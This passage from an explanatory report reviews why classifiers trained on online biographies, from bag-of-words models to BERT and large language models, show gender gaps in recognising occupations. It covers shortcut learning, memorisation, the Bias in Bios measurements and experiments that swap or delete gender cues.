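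The two studies also enlarged different parts of the model. For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues kept a pre-trained network fixed and added random combinations of its outputs, which gave the model more room to memorise but no better information about the bird. When Pham and colleagues enlarged only the last layer in a similar way, worst-group error on Waterbirds stayed near 50%. A larger pre-trained network may recognise the bird more reliably, so the background would add less information. That explanation fits the average-error argument's second prediction, that gaps shrink as a model extracts more from the same input, but Pham and colleagues left the cause to later work.

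### Why the easy cue comes first

Training often stops before a model reaches its final solution, so the order in which it learns features matters too. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complex ones, which is known as simplicity bias. Research from 2020, reviewed in *Sometimes less is more* (2026), found that this bias can be strong enough for a network to rely on the simplest feature alone.

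Learning the easy cue also slows the learning of everything else, because examples the model already gets right pull only weakly on the weights. In the surgeon and nurse example, the 2,000 people start with a combined pull of 1,000 towards any text feature that would help equally in every case. Once the model uses gender, this falls to 436, and half of it comes from the 250 counter-stereotypical cases. The female nurses and male surgeons, who make up most of the data, now contribute little to learning what nurses and surgeons do.

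*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for this effect (the gradient is the sum of all the pulls). *Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves that, in a simplified network with two linked features of unequal strength, strengthening the stronger feature further reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one.

The same paper reports an experiment on coloured images of handwritten digits. The network had to separate low digits from high ones, and colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of the training images. In the test images colour agreed only 10% of the time, and accuracy was 23.7%, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on grey images. The researchers had deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the images, so shape could predict the label at most 75% of the time. Colour was the more accurate cue in training, so the average-error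 argument alone is enough to predict that the network would use it.

The paper's CelebA experiment is more informative, since hair colour is visible in the photograph. Ordinary training reached 94.6% accuracy on average and 40.4% on blond men, who appeared in 1,387 of the 162,000 training images. The researchers added a penalty that discourages very confident outputs, so that examples the network already gets right keep influencing the weights. Accuracy on blond men rose to 83.2%, while the average fell to 91.6%. This supports the starvation account, because the photographs and the size of each group stayed the same. However, some of the gain may have come from tuning the penalty separately for blond and dark hair.

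How much easier must a cue be to come first? *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition for the early stage of training in a simplified network:

strength of spurious feature × (2α − 1) > strength of core feature

Here α is the share of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. If α is 87.5%, as for gender among the surgeons and nurses, the spurious feature has to be a third stronger than the core one to meet the condition. If α is 50%, the condition can't hold. Imbalance therefore affects what a network learns first as well as how much it eventually gains from a cue.

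"Strength" is harder to measure in real data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* notes that, for natural images, it remains unclear exactly what makes one feature easier to learn than another.

### When the delay becomes permanent

Learning the core feature slowly would matter little if the network still learned it eventually. That seems to depend on how rare the exceptions are and whether the network can memorise them.

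*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a case without memorisation, because the network trains on new examples at every step. The label depends on whether two yes-or-no features match, so neither feature is useful without the other. A third feature is not part of the rule but usually agrees with the label. The matching rule is always right, so a network that has learned it would gain no accuracy from the third feature.

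They prove that the network learns the third feature first and exponentially fast, and that this suppresses the matching rule. As the exceptions become vanishingly rare, accuracy on them falls towards zero, even with roughly enough data to teach the rule if the third feature were absent. If the exceptions keep a constant share of the data, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the rule. The shortcut remains in a separate part of the network.

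*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) compares training with and without the opportunity to memorise. Its simulated data had a core feature that could determine the label and a spurious feature that was easier to learn but agreed with the label only 90% of the time. Both versions of the model began by using the spurious feature. When examples had no identifying details, errors on the minority of examples where the spurious feature disagreed with the label gradually moved the model towards the core feature, and it went on to classify new minority examples correctly. When examples did have such details, the model memorised the minority and its loss reached zero. Training then stopped correcting its reliance on the spurious feature, and it failed on new minority examples.

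Researchers also looked for memorisation in Waterbirds by estimating how much the prediction for each training photograph depended on having that photograph in the training data. Predictions for minority photographs, such as waterbirds on land, depended on it more, as one would expect if the network learned the majority through a general pattern and the exceptions one at a time.

This qualifies the older claim that simplicity bias makes networks ignore harder features. Over a long enough training run, learning order alone may only delay learning the harder feature, unless the exceptions are extremely rare. Memorising the exceptions can make the delay permanent, because it removes the errors that would have led the network to learn the harder feature.

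### Correlation strength, capacity and training time

In a controlled experiment on images, *Correct-N-Contrast* (Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022) varied how often a digit's colour matched its class. As they matched more often, accuracy on the worst-performing group fell. The network's last hidden layer, from which it predicts the class, also carried more information about colour and less about the digit. The fall in accuracy fits the prediction that gaps grow with imbalance.

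Hall and colleagues also varied the model and the length of training, using CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of 100 kinds of object. As with the clothing photographs in the previous section, they used two classes, and inverted colours stood in for gender.

Bias amplification was strongest early in training. In a run where 80% of one class and 20% of the other were inverted, the network quickly became accurate on photographs that fitted the pattern but was very inaccurate on those that broke it. Accuracy on the exceptions then rose slowly, and amplification declined before increasing slightly near the end. When the researchers instead had the network predict inversion, with the object as the correlated cue, its early predictions showed a weaker link between the two than the data did. In both cases the network first learned to detect inversion, the easier feature, which in the second case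 was the task itself.

To vary the difficulty more gradually, the team blended two photographs, one that determined the class and one that indicated the group. Amplification was negative when the class photograph was much clearer. It began to rise once the group photograph made up more than half of the blend, and became positive as its share grew further.

As networks gained layers or channels, their amplification of the correlation first fell and then rose, with the smallest networks amplifying it most. Hall and colleagues suggest that small networks can extract only the easy cue, while very large ones extract both features and use the cue to become more confident. Test accuracy kept rising with size, so the most accurate network was not the one that amplified least. This is compatible with the findings of Pham and colleagues, who measured accuracy on the worst group, because a network can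 become more accurate on every group while its errors line up more closely with the correlation.

Once the training set passed a certain size, adding more data reduced amplification. Very small training sets also produced little amplification, probably because the networks learned accidental patterns instead of the intended correlation.

*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) analyses a simplified model in which two groups can differ in how their features relate to the label and in how noisy their labels are. It uses "bias amplification" in another sense, comparing the error gap between groups under one shared model with the gap when each group has its own model. A shared model can widen the gap even when the groups are equal in size and there is no spurious correlation. In this theory, longer training tends to increase the amplification in large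 models and reduce it in small ones, and some gaps remain however large the model becomes. If female and male surgeons describe their work differently, balancing their numbers may therefore leave a gap that average error doesn't explain.

### Optimisers and the amount of data

Research from 2025 and 2026 shows that learning order depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns the pulls into changes in the weights, as well as on the network. Earlier work often treated it as a fixed property of neural networks. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares the standard optimiser, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), with a popular alternative, Adam. On simulated data where a complex feature fully determined the label, a network trained with Adam used that feature more, and the simple spurious one less, than a network trained with SGD. However, switching to Adam had made no difference in the small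 two-dimensional example in *Gradient Starvation*.

Which optimiser works better can depend on how prominent the misleading feature is. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares SGD with a newer optimiser, Muon, on digit images that contained a misleading pixel. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was the dominant feature and simplicity bias favoured it. Muon learned both features at about the same time and did better when the pixel was bright. The size of each training step can also matter. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that larger steps make networks less dependent on spurious features.

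More data can also change which features a network uses. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) compares learning to compressing a dataset. A complex rule takes more space to describe than a simple shortcut, but it can save space on every example it predicts well. The shortcut therefore gives the shorter total description when there are few examples, but the complex rule can become the shorter option once there are enough. On a partly synthetic benchmark, neural networks also moved from the simple shortcut to the complex rule as the amount of data grew.

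This qualifies the earlier finding that ten times as much data leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, because that calculation gave the model only gender to work with. If the text contains a better rule that is hard to learn, more biographies may help the model learn it. But they won't remove the advantage of using gender when the text is ambiguous even to the best possible reader.

### Which account applies to biographies

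The accounts cover different reasons why a model might continue to use gender, and they differ on whether further training would help.

| Situation | Why the model still uses gender | Effect of longer training on the same data |
|---|---|---|
| The text leaves real doubt about the occupation | Gender lowers average error | Little or none |
| The text could settle the occupation, but training stops early or the model is too small | The model learned the easier cue first | Can help if the model is large enough |
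| The text could settle the occupation, but the model has memorised the exceptions | No errors remain to correct the pattern | Little or none |

A simple classifier that counts words has limited capacity to memorise a quarter of a million biographies, so average error is probably the main explanation for its gaps. Memorisation is more plausible when a large network trains on the same biographies many times. A model that trains on each text only once has much less opportunity to memorise it.

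None of the experiments in this section used biographies, and most used images with two classes and one artificial or easily visible cue. The smallest groups are similar in size, with 1,308 female surgeons in the biography training data and 1,387 blond men in CelebA, each less than 1% of its dataset. But it is less clear that gender is the easier feature to learn in a biography. The word "surgery" is as simple as the word "she", so learning order may favour gender only where separating two occupations, such as physician and surgeon, takes a combination of words.

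The little evidence from text also suggests smaller effects than in images. To counteract memorisation, Bayat and colleagues designed a training method that gives more weight to examples a model gets wrong when it hasn't trained on them. The method raised worst-group accuracy from 47.2% to 90.5% on the face images of CelebA, but only from 67.9% to 74.6% on the sentence pairs of MultiNLI.

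## Measurements on classifiers trained on online biographies

The first prediction of the average-error argument was that TPR gaps grow with gender imbalance and change sign where men are the minority. The biographies in *Bias in Bios* allow a direct test because their 28 occupations range from rappers, who are about 10% women, to dietitians, who are about 93% women.

### Building the dataset

De-Arteaga and colleagues drew their biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for lines that begin with two capitalised words followed by "is a" or "is an" and an occupation from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' classification, as in "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". They used a small part of the archive to identify the 28 most frequent occupations. They merged some variants, so an economics professor counts as a professor, and then searched sixteen crawls from 2014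 to 2018. They treated two biographies as duplicates if the names and the occupation matched.

The dataset contains 397,340 biographies. The most common occupation is professor, with 118,400 biographies, and the least common is rapper, with 1,406. The researchers split each occupation's biographies into 65% for training, 10% for validation and 25% for testing, so that rare occupations appear in all three parts.

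Each biography's occupation label comes from its opening sentence, which the classifier never receives. This method made such a large dataset possible because nobody had to label the biographies by hand, but it treats the opening sentence as correct by definition. A surgeon who teaches at a university is labeled a professor if her biography introduces her as one.

De-Arteaga and colleagues infer each person's gender from the pronouns in their biography. They consider the pronouns likely to match how the person identifies, because people usually write their own online biographies in the third person, or someone who knows them does. The researchers can't confirm who wrote any particular biography.

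In July 2019 De-Arteaga and colleagues released code for rebuilding the dataset from the archive, and later studies use copies of slightly different sizes. *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi, 2019) gives counts by occupation and gender, but the headings of its two columns are swapped. It lists 289 female and 3,696 male dietitians, and 11,637 female and 2,023 male surgeons. With the headings corrected, women are 92.7% of the dietitians, 90.9% of the nurses and 14.8% of the surgeons. The figure for nurses is consistent with Orgad and Belinkov's figure of over 90%, and the figure for surgeons is close to the 14.6% in De-Arteaga and colleagues' test data. All later counts from this table use the corrected headings.

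### Three kinds of classifier

De-Arteaga and colleagues trained three classifiers that take in a biography in different ways.

The simplest classifier is the bag of words described earlier, which uses only the presence of each word and ignores word order. For each occupation, a logistic regression gives every word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in the biography. The classifier predicts the occupation with the highest score.

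The second classifier replaces each word with a word embedding, a list of numbers calculated so that words used in similar contexts have similar numbers. It averages the embeddings of all the words in a biography and applies the same kind of logistic regression to the average. The embeddings came from a much larger body of web text, so they could contain an association between "she" and "nurse" before the classifier trained on any biographies.

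The third classifier is a recurrent neural network. It processes the embeddings in order, once forwards and once backwards, so it can take account of a word's neighbours. An attention mechanism then gives each word a weight, and the network predicts the occupation from the weighted average.

### Gaps follow the female share

For each of the 28 occupations, the researchers calculated the TPR gap on the test biographies, with names and pronouns left in, and compared it with the occupation's female share in the dataset. The correlation was 0.85 for the bag of words, 0.86 for the word embeddings and 0.82 for the neural network.

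Within an occupation, the classifiers tended to miss the minority gender more often, so the gap changed sign as predicted. If they had generally done worse on women's biographies, the gap would have been negative in every occupation.

Correlation measures how closely the gaps follow the female share, not how large they are. A correlation of 0.85 could come from gaps between −1 and +1 point or between −30 and +30 points. The surgeon example gives an idea of how large the gaps are.

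### How a gap compounds an imbalance

Women are 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. The bag-of-words classifier recognises 54.5% of them and 71% of the men. Out of every 1,000 surgeons, it therefore finds about 80 of the 146 women and 606 of the 854 men:

women's share of the surgeons found = 80 ÷ (80 + 606) = 11.6%

De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the minority gender has the lower TPR. Suppose an occupation has N people, and women are a fraction π of them, with π below one half. Write T_w and T_m for the women's and men's TPR. The classifier correctly labels N × π × T_w women and N × (1 − π) × T_m men. Dividing one by the other gives

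women found ÷ men found = [π ÷ (1 − π)] × (T_w ÷ T_m)

The first factor is the ratio of women to men in the occupation. If T_w is less than T_m, the second factor is below one, so there are fewer women per man among the people the classifier finds than in the occupation. For surgeons, the second factor is 54.5 ÷ 71, or 0.77.

The proof holds for any value of π. The condition that women are a minority only ensures that the change worsens an existing imbalance. If the majority had the lower TPR, its share would fall and the people correctly identified would be closer to balanced.

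The fall in women's share of the surgeons found depends on the ratio of the true positive rates (TPRs) for women and men, while the TPR gap is the difference between them. With a gap of 16.5 points, women would make up 12.4% of the surgeons found if the rates were 80% for women and 96.5% for men, but only 8.6% if the rates were 20% and 36.5%. The same gap therefore does more harm in an occupation that the classifier recognises poorly.

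The theorem, like the TPR, leaves out people whom the classifier wrongly labels as surgeons, so women's share of a recruiter's full list could be higher or lower than 11.6%.

De-Arteaga and colleagues connect the result to compounding injustice, a concept from political philosophy. It holds that people have a duty not to harm someone in a way that draws on an earlier injustice against them and makes it worse. On this view, the classifier's effect on surgeons is a form of indirect discrimination if past discrimination is the reason so few of them are women, although the calculated effect is the same whatever the reason.

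### Newer classifiers on the same biographies

Later researchers replaced the recurrent network with language models pre-trained on a large amount of general text, mainly BERT and its successor RoBERTa. Researchers can either freeze the model and train only a final layer on the biographies, or fine-tune the model, which adjusts all of its weights.

Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, did both with RoBERTa and found similar trends for DeBERTa. *LEACE* (2023), which proposes a method for erasing a concept such as gender from a model's representations, reports the correlation for BERT before any erasure.

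| Source | Classifier | Correlation of TPR gap with female share |
|---|---|---|
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Bag of words | 0.85 |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Word embeddings | 0.86 |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Recurrent network | 0.82 |
| *LEACE* | BERT representations | 0.87 |
| Orgad and colleagues | RoBERTa, frozen | 0.84 |
| Orgad and colleagues | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.76 |

The pattern holds for all of these models, though it is somewhat weaker in the fine-tuned one. The 0.76 is an average over ten training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.07, so a single run could easily have been near 0.84.

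The gaps are smaller in the more accurate models. Frozen RoBERTa was right 82.4% of the time, and its average absolute gap across occupations was 11 points. Fine-tuning raised accuracy to 86.1% and reduced the average gap to 8.5 points. *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (2020) compared four sizes of BERT by the slope of the line relating the gap to an occupation's share of women. The slope was 0.36 for the two smallest models, 0.34 for the next and 0.29 for the largest, while accuracy rose from 85% to 87%. At a slope of 0.36, the gap rises by 29 points between an occupation with 10% women and one with 90%, compared with 23 points at 0.29.

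Both results fit the second prediction, that gaps shrink when a model extracts more from the same text. But the gaps shrink slowly, since a model with more than ten times as many parameters still had about four fifths of the smaller model's slope.

The size of a gap depends on more than an occupation's gender imbalance. In *How Optimal Transport Can Tackle Gender Biases in Multi-Class Neural-Network Classifiers*, Jourdan, Tshiongo Kaninku and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa five times and averaged the results. Among the 16 most frequent occupations, only surgeons (in favour of men) and models (in favour of women) had gaps of more than 10 points. Nurses and software engineers are about as unbalanced, but their gaps were smaller. This is probably because their biographies contain more distinctive words, so gender would add less information.

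Physicians are a clearer exception. Women are 49.5% of them, so a rule based only on the share of women in each occupation would predict almost no gap. Jourdan, Loubes and colleagues (2023), in *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?*, trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and found that it recognised female physicians more often than male ones. This is compatible with the average-error argument, because the share of women in an occupation matters relative to the shares in the occupations it resembles. The word "she" favours physician when the text suggests either a physician or a surgeon, but favours nurse when it suggests either a physician or a nurse. The higher recognition rate for female physicians would then mean that confusion with occupations like surgeon is more common or has more effect than confusion with occupations like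 nurse, which the study did not test.

### Results that depend on the test data

The test biographies are as unbalanced as the training biographies, so the pattern could come from the test set. To check this, Orgad and Belinkov also tested a fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier on balanced sets, with equal numbers of men and women in every occupation. The correlation was 0.78 on the original test set and 0.75 on the balanced ones. It could hardly have changed much, because each true positive rate is calculated within one group and doesn't depend on the size of the others.

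Precision, the share of people labelled as surgeons who are surgeons, behaves differently because it depends on how many non-surgeons there are to mislabel. In the same experiment, the correlation between the precision gap and the female share changed from 0.71 on the original test set to −0.80 or −0.89 on the balanced test sets.

The example of 1,000 surgeons and 1,000 nurses shows how the sign can flip. If the text alone predicts occupation with 84% accuracy, the best classifier labels 54% of female surgeons and 3% of female nurses as surgeons, compared with 98% of male surgeons and 53% of male nurses.

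| Test data | Women labelled surgeon who are surgeons | Men labelled surgeon who are surgeons |
|---|---|---|
| Original groups (150, 900, 850 and 100 people) | 75% | 94% |
| Four equal groups | 95% | 65% |

Both rows show results for the same classifier. In the original data, there are few female surgeons, and enough of the 900 female nurses are mislabelled as surgeons to lower the precision for women. Balancing the data removes this effect. The classifier needs stronger evidence to label a woman a surgeon, so the label is more often correct when it does. Someone who looked only at precision on the balanced data might conclude that the classifier favoured female surgeons, even though it misses nearly half of them.

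### Large language models

Large language models can label a biography from a written instruction, without training on the dataset. Any link they make between gender and occupation then comes from their general training text.

In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) tested four open models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. They took 135 women's and 135 men's biographies from each occupation, with names and pronouns removed, and inserted each of 470 first names into every biography. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between how female a name is and how often the model recognised the occupation was 0.68 for dietitians and −0.55 for pastors. One dietitian's biography was labelled "personal trainer" with the names Duc and Hunter but "dietitian" with Laquinta and Bonnie. Like the trained classifiers, the models generally did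 better when the name matched the majority gender of a strongly unbalanced occupation.

These correlations are across names within one occupation, so they can't be compared with the 0.85 across occupations. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) had Llama-3.1 label a reduced version of the dataset and found a root-mean-square TPR gap, which gives extra weight to large gaps, of 28.5 points. *What's in a Name?* (2019) found a gap of 17.3 points for a classifier trained on the full dataset. The language model may well have larger gaps, but random variation always increases this measure, and it does so more in a reduced dataset.

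*Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) tested 16 open models on 30,000 biographies and compared the occupations they predicted for women with those they predicted for men. It used total variation distance, the share of predicted occupations for women that would have to change for the two distributions to match. The distance was 28.3% for one small model with 47.1% accuracy and 13.3% for another with only 28.7% accuracy.

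Neither number shows whether the model treats equally qualified people differently. Men and women in the dataset hold different jobs, so even a classifier that labelled everyone correctly would have a distance of about 23%, according to the counts from Prost and colleagues. The less accurate model has a lower distance than that.

The evidence that gaps follow the female share across all 28 occupations therefore comes mainly from classifiers trained on the biographies. The name experiment gives similar evidence for large language models, but it used models that are small by the standards of late 2026.

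### Wrong labels and unusual people

Labels taken automatically from web pages will contain mistakes. *MultiContrievers* (2024), a study of search models, checked 20 random biographies by hand and found every label correct. This is only weak evidence that the labels are accurate, because even with an error rate as high as 14%, a sample of 20 would contain no errors about 5% of the time.

Random labelling mistakes tend to make a measured gap smaller. Suppose 5% of the people labelled as surgeons have some other job, equally often among men and women, and the classifier never predicts that they are surgeons. The real TPRs would then be 74.7% for men and 57.4% for women, and the real gap would be −17.4 points instead of the measured −16.5. Mistakes about gender have a similar effect. If 1% of the male surgeons were counted as women because of the pronouns in their biographies, about 116 men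 would be added to the 2,023 women and would move the women's rate towards the men's. Mistakes could create a gap where none exists only if they affected men and women unevenly, for example if web pages more often introduced female surgeons by some other title.

The people in the dataset also differ from the workforce. They all have an English biography online that begins in a particular way, and 30% are professors. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it undermines the findings. They are probably right about the correlation, because the gaps and the female shares come from the same data. The sizes of the gaps are less likely to hold for other kinds of text. A CV is longer than the median biography, which has 72 tokens, and usually lists job titles, so a classifier might identify the occupation more easily and have smaller gaps.

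### Small groups and unstable gaps

The dataset is large, but it has few people of one gender in some occupations. According to the corrected counts, it has 136 female rappers, 211 female DJs, 259 male yoga teachers, 268 male paralegals, 282 male interior designers and 289 male dietitians. A quarter of each group, between 34 and 72 people, goes into the test set. If a classifier recognises about half of them, the margin of error on that rate is 17 points either way for 34 people and 12 points for 72. The gap of −16.5 points for surgeons is more precise, with a margin of error of about 5 points, because the test set has about 500 female surgeons.

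Companies often have much less data than this. Jourdan and colleagues drew 50 random samples at each of four sizes, from 10,000 to 120,000 biographies, and trained a separate DistilBERT model on each. Every sample kept the original share of women in each occupation. At sample sizes of 10,000 and 20,000, the gender gaps varied widely between models. Most of these models missed female surgeons more often than male ones, but some missed male surgeons more often.

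Chance can explain much of this. A sample of 10,000 has 51 female surgeons, and only about 15 of them are in the test portion. If the true rates were 54.5% for women and 71% for men, as with the bag-of-words classifier, roughly one sample in nine would show a gap in favour of women. A company that trained one model on one such sample could easily reach the wrong conclusion about which gender the model disadvantages.

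For small samples, Jourdan and colleagues recommend the difference between the share of all women and the share of all men who receive a given label, which is steadier because it uses everyone in the test set. However, like total variation distance, it isn't zero for a perfect classifier, so it measures something different. They also advise training several models and reporting how much the results vary.

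Unstable gaps are a good reason to distrust a figure for rappers or DJs from a single run, but a weaker reason to doubt the overall pattern. Random errors in the 28 gaps would normally lower their correlation with the female share, yet the correlation stays between about 0.76 and 0.87 across several models and research teams.

### Why the correlation doesn't show that a model uses gender

A classifier's gender gaps could follow the share of women in each occupation even if the classifier doesn't respond to gender. Besides having different specialisms, men and women in the same occupation may present themselves differently. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research which found that women on LinkedIn described their accomplishments more modestly than men and were less likely to fill in the free-form sections.

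Suppose some surgeons write biographies mostly about operations, and the rest write mostly about teaching and patient care. A classifier with no information about gender correctly labels 80% of the first group and 40% of the second as surgeons. If 77.5% of the men and 36% of the women write mostly about operations, the classifier will correctly label 71% of the men and about 54.5% of the women. These invented numbers reproduce the real gap almost exactly, even though the classifier would always give a man and a woman with the same biography the same label.

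The same mechanism can produce the correlation. Most surgeons' biographies are about men, so the classifier learns to recognise surgeons mainly by what male surgeons write, and it likewise learns to recognise nurses mainly by what female nurses write, because most nurses' biographies are about women. The minority in each occupation fits the learned description less well, and the mismatch tends to be worse when the minority is smaller. In this account, training on average loss still contributes by giving the majority's way of writing more influence, but the gender cue plays no part.

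Removing the pronoun should reduce the bias if the classifier responds to "she", but would do nothing if it responds to other content in the biography. Some of that content may be real evidence about the person's work.

Measured gaps sometimes differ from the effects of gender cues. *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models* (2024) fine-tuned BERT and a related model, ALBERT, on the biographies. It compared the usual TPR gap with the gap between versions of the same biographies with male and female cues. In a few occupations, including DJ and pastor, the two gaps favoured opposite genders. Explicit cues can't explain the usual gap in those occupations, since on their own they would have favoured the other gender.

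## Experiments that remove or swap the gender cue

A measured TPR gap reflects both gender cues and other differences between men's and women's biographies. An experiment can separate the two by changing "she" to "he" and leaving every other word alone. If the predicted occupation changes, the pronoun must be the cause.

As De-Arteaga and colleagues point out, this gender-swap test shows only what a classifier would predict if the same biography used the other gender's pronouns. If a female surgeon had been a man, she might have chosen another specialism or described the same work differently, so the test doesn't show what the classifier would have predicted in that case.

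### Swapping pronouns and titles

De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names from all 99,335 test biographies, swapped male and female pronouns and titles, and compared the new predictions with the original ones.

| Classifier | Predictions that changed | Approximate number of biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 5.5% | 5,500 |
| Word embeddings | 12.2% | 12,100 |
| Recurrent network | 4.6% | 4,600 |

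All three classifiers therefore respond to gender cues, which the correlations in the previous section couldn't show. The percentages count every changed label, including those that went from wrong to right or from one wrong occupation to another, so they are not error rates. The word-embedding classifier may be the most sensitive because it averages all the words in a biography, which can blur the terms that identify an occupation and make the prediction depend more on gender cues.

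Some predictions in this test may have changed because the swapped biographies lacked the first names included in the originals. Words such as "husband" also stayed in place, so a woman's biography could contain both "he" and "husband", which probably weakened the effect of the swap.

An and colleagues' experiment, which inserted 470 first names into the same biographies, is also a swap test, but a name carries more information than a pronoun. They note that language models also treat names differently depending on how common they are, how many tokens they take up and whether they belong to someone famous. They also measured how feminine each name was in the models' internal representations, but this was of limited use in predicting which occupations the models would choose.

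### Which occupations the classifier confuses

To find out which mistakes the cues cause, De-Arteaga and colleagues looked for people whom the bag-of-words classifier labels wrongly with the original cues and correctly with the swapped ones. These are the five largest figures for women and the five largest for men:

| Gender | Correct occupation | Label with the original cues | Reported percentage |
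|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Rapper | Model | 14.7% |
| Women | Pastor | Teacher | 8.5% |
| Women | Software engineer | Professor | 6.5% |
| Women | Surgeon | Professor | 4.8% |
| Women | Surgeon | Physician | 3.8% |
| Men | Paralegal | Attorney | 7.1% |
| Men | Interior designer | Architect | 4.7% |
| Men | Dietitian | Professor | 4.3% |
| Men | Interior designer | Photographer | 3.5% |
| Men | Yoga teacher | Teacher | 3.3% |

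In each row, the wrong label is an occupation with a larger share of the person's own gender. Nurse is not among the wrong labels for female surgeons, so the confusion in the invented surgeon and nurse example is not the most common one in the real data.

De-Arteaga and colleagues report that, of the female rappers whom the classifier labels correctly only after the swap, it had labeled 14.7% as "model" before the swap.

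However, the published figures can't all fit that definition. Everyone in such a group starts with one of 27 wrong labels, so the percentages for an occupation must add up to 100 and the largest must be at least 3.7%, but for male yoga teachers it is 3.3%. The figures make more sense as shares of everyone of that gender and occupation in the test data. The test data contain about 34 female rappers, and 5 out of 34 is 14.7%.

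If that reading is right, swapping the cues corrects the labels of at least 8.6% of female surgeons (4.8% plus 3.8%). That is about half the size of the 16.5-point TPR gap for surgeons, although the swap may also make some correct labels wrong.

### Deleting the cues

Scrubbing removes the cues from the training data as well, so the classifier never learns from them. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted each person's first name and eleven words: he, she, her, his, him, hers, himself, herself, mr, mrs and ms. They then retrained all three classifiers.

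Overall accuracy stayed about the same. The TPR gaps shrank, but some were still very large, and they still followed the female share:

| Classifier | Correlation of TPR gap with female share, cues included | After scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Word embeddings | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Recurrent network | 0.82 | 0.74 |

Orgad and colleagues scrubbed a longer list of words, including "husband" and "wife", and found a similar pattern with RoBERTa. In the fine-tuned model, the average absolute gap fell from 8.5 to 7.2 points and the correlation from 0.76 to 0.70. In the frozen model, the average gap stayed at about 11 points.

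After scrubbing, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 86.1% to 85.1% when fine-tuned and from 82.4% to 80.7% when frozen. These losses are weak evidence of gender's value as a cue, because the test set had equal numbers of men and women in every occupation, which makes gender unhelpful. In the surgeon and nurse example, a classifier that is 84% accurate from the text alone drops to 74% on four equal groups if it also uses gender as it would on the original data. By that reasoning, scrubbing should have raised RoBERTa's accuracy. It may have fallen because RoBERTa was pre-trained on complete sentences, and deleting words leaves broken ones.

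Scrubbing makes a bigger difference when the labels have a gender penalty built in, unlike occupation labels taken from a biography's first sentence. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, used 24,000 artificial CVs, each with one unbiased suitability score and one deliberately biased by gender. They trained models on the biased scores, then checked how many of the 100 best candidates by the unbiased scores appeared in each model's top 100. With the original biographies, the models found 90% to 98% of the qualified men but only 35% to 47% of the qualified women. With scrubbed biographies, they found 78% to 86% of the men and 61% to 71% of the women. Gender helped predict the biased scores no matter how much the rest of the CV revealed, so deleting the gender cues removed much of the bias.

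### Gender in the remaining text

The gaps that remain after scrubbing must come from the remaining text. De-Arteaga and colleagues show that if men and women in an occupation wrote the same kinds of biography apart from the deleted words, every TPR gap would be zero and no model could predict gender from the scrubbed text better than chance. Their gender predictors were 65.5% and 68.2% accurate on scrubbed biographies, and chance was 50% because the sample was balanced by gender within each occupation, so the remaining text must differ between men and women.

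Other studies report higher figures, but they don't all measure the same thing. In *TaCo* (2023), Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues trained RoBERTa to predict gender, and its accuracy fell only from 99% to 90% when they removed the explicit cues. Their data kept the original gender imbalance between occupations, so the model could infer gender partly from the job. They calculate that occupation alone gives 62% accuracy. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys found accuracies of 74.5% to 80.2% with nine text-embedding models, on CVs balanced by gender within broad sectors.

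Orgad and colleagues measured how much gender information remains in a model trained to predict occupation. A simple classifier identified gender from RoBERTa's internal representation of a biography 90.7% of the time when RoBERTa had ordinary training and 68.8% of the time when it was trained with scrubbing.

Orgad and colleagues also looked for the words that predicted gender. They trained a gender predictor, deleted the strongest words for each gender, and repeated the process. Across all occupations, the words that predicted women included "husband", "children" and "nurse", and those for men included "computer", "software" and "sports". Many of these words reflect who does which job, so they repeated the search among nurses only. The words for women then included "husband", "midwife" and "faculty", and those for men included "emergency", "mental" and "forces".

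Some of these proxies may indicate what kind of nursing a person does. Deleting "husband" from a nurse's biography removes nothing relevant to the job, but deleting "midwife" or "emergency" might remove useful information. De-Arteaga and colleagues plotted every word's frequency against its correlation with gender and concluded that deleting all the correlated words would not be feasible.

### Attention to the word "women"

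A proxy can be present in the text without affecting the predicted occupation. De-Arteaga and colleagues examined the recurrent network's attention weights to check whether it uses proxies. They compared the weights on the strongest proxies, of which "women" was the strongest, in two occupation classifiers, one trained with explicit gender cues and one without.

The classifier trained without the cues gave "women" larger weights in every occupation. The weights for "husband" and "wife" rose too, but by less. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that the network probably uses such words as proxies once the pronouns are gone.

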